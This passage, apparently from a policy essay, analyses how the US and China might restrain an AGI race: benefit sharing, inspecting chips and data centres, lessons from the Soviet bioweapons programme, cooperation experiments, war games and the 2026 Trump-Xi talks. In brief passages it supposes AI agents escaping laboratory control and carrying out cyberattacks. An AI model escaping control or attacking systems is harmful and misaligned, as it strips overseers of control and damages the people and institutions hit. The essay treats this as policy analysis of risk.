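A leading country could promise its rival a share of the benefits of AGI, such as medicines, income or access to the system. But nothing would force the winner to keep that promise, a problem Fearon described in his work on war. Sharing before either country has AGI is more believable. The countries could build AI in a joint laboratory, or the leader could supply chips and models year by year as long as its rival kept to the agreement.

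The United States tried something similar with nuclear energy. From 1953, its Atoms for Peace programme offered reactor technology to countries that promised to use it peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. Peaceful and military uses are at least as hard to separate in AI, so a leader that shares its best systems may be arming its rival. Two countries also cannot share the power to dominate each other. If that power is what makes first place so valuable, sharing the income from AI will do little to narrow the gap between first and second place.

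The rival also has to want what the leader offers. China had already discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, and US Treasury Secretary Bessent has said that they are ordering few H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country that fears dependence on its rival may turn down benefits that the rival could later withdraw.

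### What inspectors could see

In the repeated game, a country can only punish cheating that it detects. The next table shows how likely detection has to be, using the numbers above and assuming one inspection a year.

| Expected time until AGI | Yearly chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 13% |
| 5 years | 31% |
| 3 years | 64% |
| 2 years | Even certain detection is not enough |

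In the last row, a year is too late for a country to learn of the cheating. Monthly inspections would solve that problem, as the earlier table shows. So inspectors can be fairly unreliable if AGI is far away, but they have to be fast and accurate if it is near.

Large AI projects are easier to find than most secret weapons work because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Inspectors could track the chips from the few factories that make them, and satellites can photograph a large data centre, its cooling equipment and its power lines.

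An inspector who knows where the chips are may still not know what they are being used for, because the same machines can train a dangerous model, design a drug or answer customers' questions. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how chips are used without exposing a country's secrets. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The methods are largely independent, so a country that cheated would have to defeat several of them. Baker and colleagues also warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technology. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to start with cruder methods.

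Chips outside the owner's territory are harder to track. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. It notes that the American rule of November 2026 targets both sources. Inspectors who visited only declared sites in China would miss this computing power. They would need help from countries such as Malaysia, and from cloud companies that might not know who their real customers were.

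Smaller sites are another problem. Ten thousand H100 chips could repeat the computation behind GPT-4 in about two months, using about 14 megawatts of power, no more than a large factory uses. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, after three years those chips could do work that would have needed 270,000 at the start. Any fixed limit on computing power would therefore become looser over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty tries to allow for this by requiring monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. That would be very intrusive compared with the American export rule, which applies only above about 750 H100s.

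Inspectors have little chance of detecting a new idea. A researcher could find a much better training method with a modest number of chips and keep it secret until the agreement broke down. A country could also steal a model and store it on a few disks.

### The warning from biological weapons

Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention and nuclear arms control as examples of rivals restraining themselves when they face a common danger. The convention is a troubling example because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the convention had no inspectors to check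 their claim. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, once the deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991. In a coordination game, a state's restraint achieves very little if the other side doesn't believe in it.

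A large AI training run would be harder to hide than a laboratory that grows anthrax, which can look like one that makes vaccines and doesn't need an enormous supply of electricity. But the West learned most about Biopreparat from people who had worked there. Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its directors, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, ten years after the Sverdlovsk leak. Whistleblowers can reveal what satellites can't, but an AI agreement might not survive even a one-year delay in discovering a violation.

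### How people play such games

People cooperate more when they expect to meet again. In an experiment that the economist Pedro Dal Bó published in 2005, students played a prisoner's dilemma, and a random draw after each round decided whether the same pair would continue. They cooperated about 9 per cent of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27 per cent when the chance was a half, and 38 per cent when it was three quarters. This supports the role of *p* in RAND's model, although most choices were uncooperative even when the chance was three quarters.

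RAND's punishment is unforgiving, which would be dangerous if inspectors made mistakes. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber tested the effect of such mistakes in 2012 by having a computer sometimes reverse a player's choice, so that an honest player could appear to cheat. When the game gave players enough reason to cooperate, the successful strategies ignored a first offence, and many resumed cooperating after punishing a later one. States would probably need to tolerate a single suspicious reading from a chip monitor in the same way, though a determined cheat would try to exploit that tolerance.

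Shared danger has a less consistent effect. In a 2008 experiment, Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. Over ten rounds, each group had to pay €120 into a common fund, or its members risked losing whatever they had kept. When the risk was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent only one group did, and at 10 per cent none did. In Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race, a higher risk did not make players more careful, perhaps because a setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, rather than the whole group as in Milinski's experiment.

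Restraint also depends on whether people know where the danger begins. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in 2012 that groups usually avoided a shared disaster when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but failed when they knew only a range. Nobody knows exactly how much haste would make AI uncontrollable, so two governments that both fear a catastrophe may each gamble that it is still some way off.

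War games resemble an AI race more closely, though they are less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Teams act as governments and AI companies, choosing what to research and negotiating with one another as the technology improves. Races were common and made the simulated world less stable. Players reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Theft of AI through hacking also greatly influenced events. Good outcomes generally required rivals to cooperate.

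These findings come from the facilitators' experience. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors did not run a controlled comparison, such as letting only half of the teams inspect one another. The designers also decided how dangerous AI would be in the game, so the sessions can't show how dangerous AI is in reality. The sessions are better evidence of how a negotiation breaks down than of how often one would succeed.

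In RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises, participants play senior American officials in a crisis. In one scenario, Robot Insurgency, AI agents carry out damaging cyberattacks, and the players have to respond before they know who or what controls the agents. An attack by China would call for deterrence, while an AI that had escaped everyone's control might be a reason to work with China. Such exercises can help show which facts officials would need, but they don't measure how likely a real president would be to choose restraint, and nobody with real authority in Beijing is on the other side.

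### Would restraint help the less scrupulous state?

Opponents of a pause argue that dishonest countries would carry on after honest ones stopped. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this case after the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. It warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues) and pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

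This is a good objection to stopping alone, which is never the best choice in RAND's model. It is also a serious objection to a treaty, because the two countries may not be equally good at keeping secrets. Suppose AGI is five years away, so that a 31 per cent yearly chance of detection is needed to deter cheating. A secret American project might have a 90 per cent chance of being exposed each year by journalists, courts or disgruntled employees, while a Chinese one might have only a 20 per cent chance. America would then keep the agreement and China would break it.

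A treaty can favour the weaker side even if nobody cheats. If it froze development at today's frontier, a country six months behind could legally catch up, and the leader would lose its whole advantage. A leader will therefore want either a treaty that limits both sides' further progress or something in exchange for giving up its lead.

Bessent also blames Chinese models for AI-based cyberattacks and argues that American laboratories must stay at the frontier to protect the country. If he is right, a pause would stop defenders from improving their tools while criminals and spies kept the ones they had. An agreement could make an exception for defensive work, but a system that finds software weaknesses to repair them can also find them for an attacker.

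How much a cheating state would gain depends on how much work it could hide. A secret project that advanced at a tenth of the normal speed would make about five weeks of ordinary progress in a year. If the honest state had kept its chips and staff, it could restart as soon as it discovered the breach and would have lost little. The danger is much greater if the hidden project is large or reaches the point where AI speeds up its own improvement.

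Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States. America has more of the best chips, and its president openly says he intends to win. It also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of cheating, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Each government can therefore regard the other as less scrupulous, and each would need inspections that worked in the other's territory. American AI companies and Chinese security agencies would probably resist them.

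### The calls to slow down in 2026

In a 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked for a slower race. That September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, did the same in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept them.

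RAND's model helps explain why the evaluators came first. A company can admit an evaluator without falling behind, but one that slows down alone gives its rivals an advantage. The evaluators could make later restraint easier by giving companies, and perhaps governments, a trusted account of what the others are building. But they would need a Chinese counterpart before Washington could rely on them in an agreement with Beijing.

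The employees' warning deserves some weight because they see the systems firsthand and many would lose money if their employers slowed down. Other insiders have also become more openly worried. Alexandr Wang, who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, argued in an essay on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

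Voters might support a pause. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for that policy, commissioned the poll, though a Reuters/Ipsos survey gave similar results. But agreeing with a statement in a poll is easier than accepting slower growth or a Chinese lead. A president can also see the benefits of continuing now, in share prices and new data centres, but can't see the disasters that restraint would prevent.

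### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump did not expect the September summit in Washington to restrain AI. Just before it, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the Americans call the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI.

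An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent that had escaped an American laboratory attacked a Chinese bank. It could also give both governments shared evidence that AI is hard to control. But each government would have to report embarrassing failures to its main rival, and those reports might reveal how advanced its own systems were. The announcements did not oblige either side to slow any research.

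On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be a useful start on verification, since inspectors can't enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities until both sides agree how to measure them.

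Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides described the result differently. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions by AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to Chinese state media, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to a Czech report (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the agreement Bessent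 described would extend that promise to other major military operations.

In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The two statements may be consistent, since a president who thinks only two countries matter could refuse to be bound by an international body and still make a bargain with the other country.

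Bessent's version of the promise covers the use of AI in war, so even if both governments fully accept it, they remain free to build more capable systems as fast as they can. Bessent treated the race and the military promise as separate matters. In RAND's terms, the promise doesn't affect the value of being first or the advantage of speed. By making an accidental war less likely, it might slightly lower the expected harm from racing. That would be good in itself, but it would also weaken one of the reasons for restraint.

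The promise would also be hard to enforce. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Under pressure to decide quickly, he said, commanders without clear limits could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An outside observer can't tell whether an officer considered a strike for ten minutes or approved it as soon as the machine suggested it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to decide which military actions count as major.

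Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington issued its rule against Chinese use of American chips abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department helped write it. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. A state following RAND's strategy of permanent punishment would have stopped cooperating at once. But on 24 November, China extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium and other minerals bound for the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said Beijing was being patient and still had "many options". China had other reasons to avoid a quarrel, including a trade truce that runs until January and a Communist Party congress in 2027.

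Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They could agree there to test a model together or to tell each other where their largest data centres are. Neither step would slow the race, but in both cases the governments would share information they now keep secret. They would need to share such information before either could check that the other was keeping to a limit on development.
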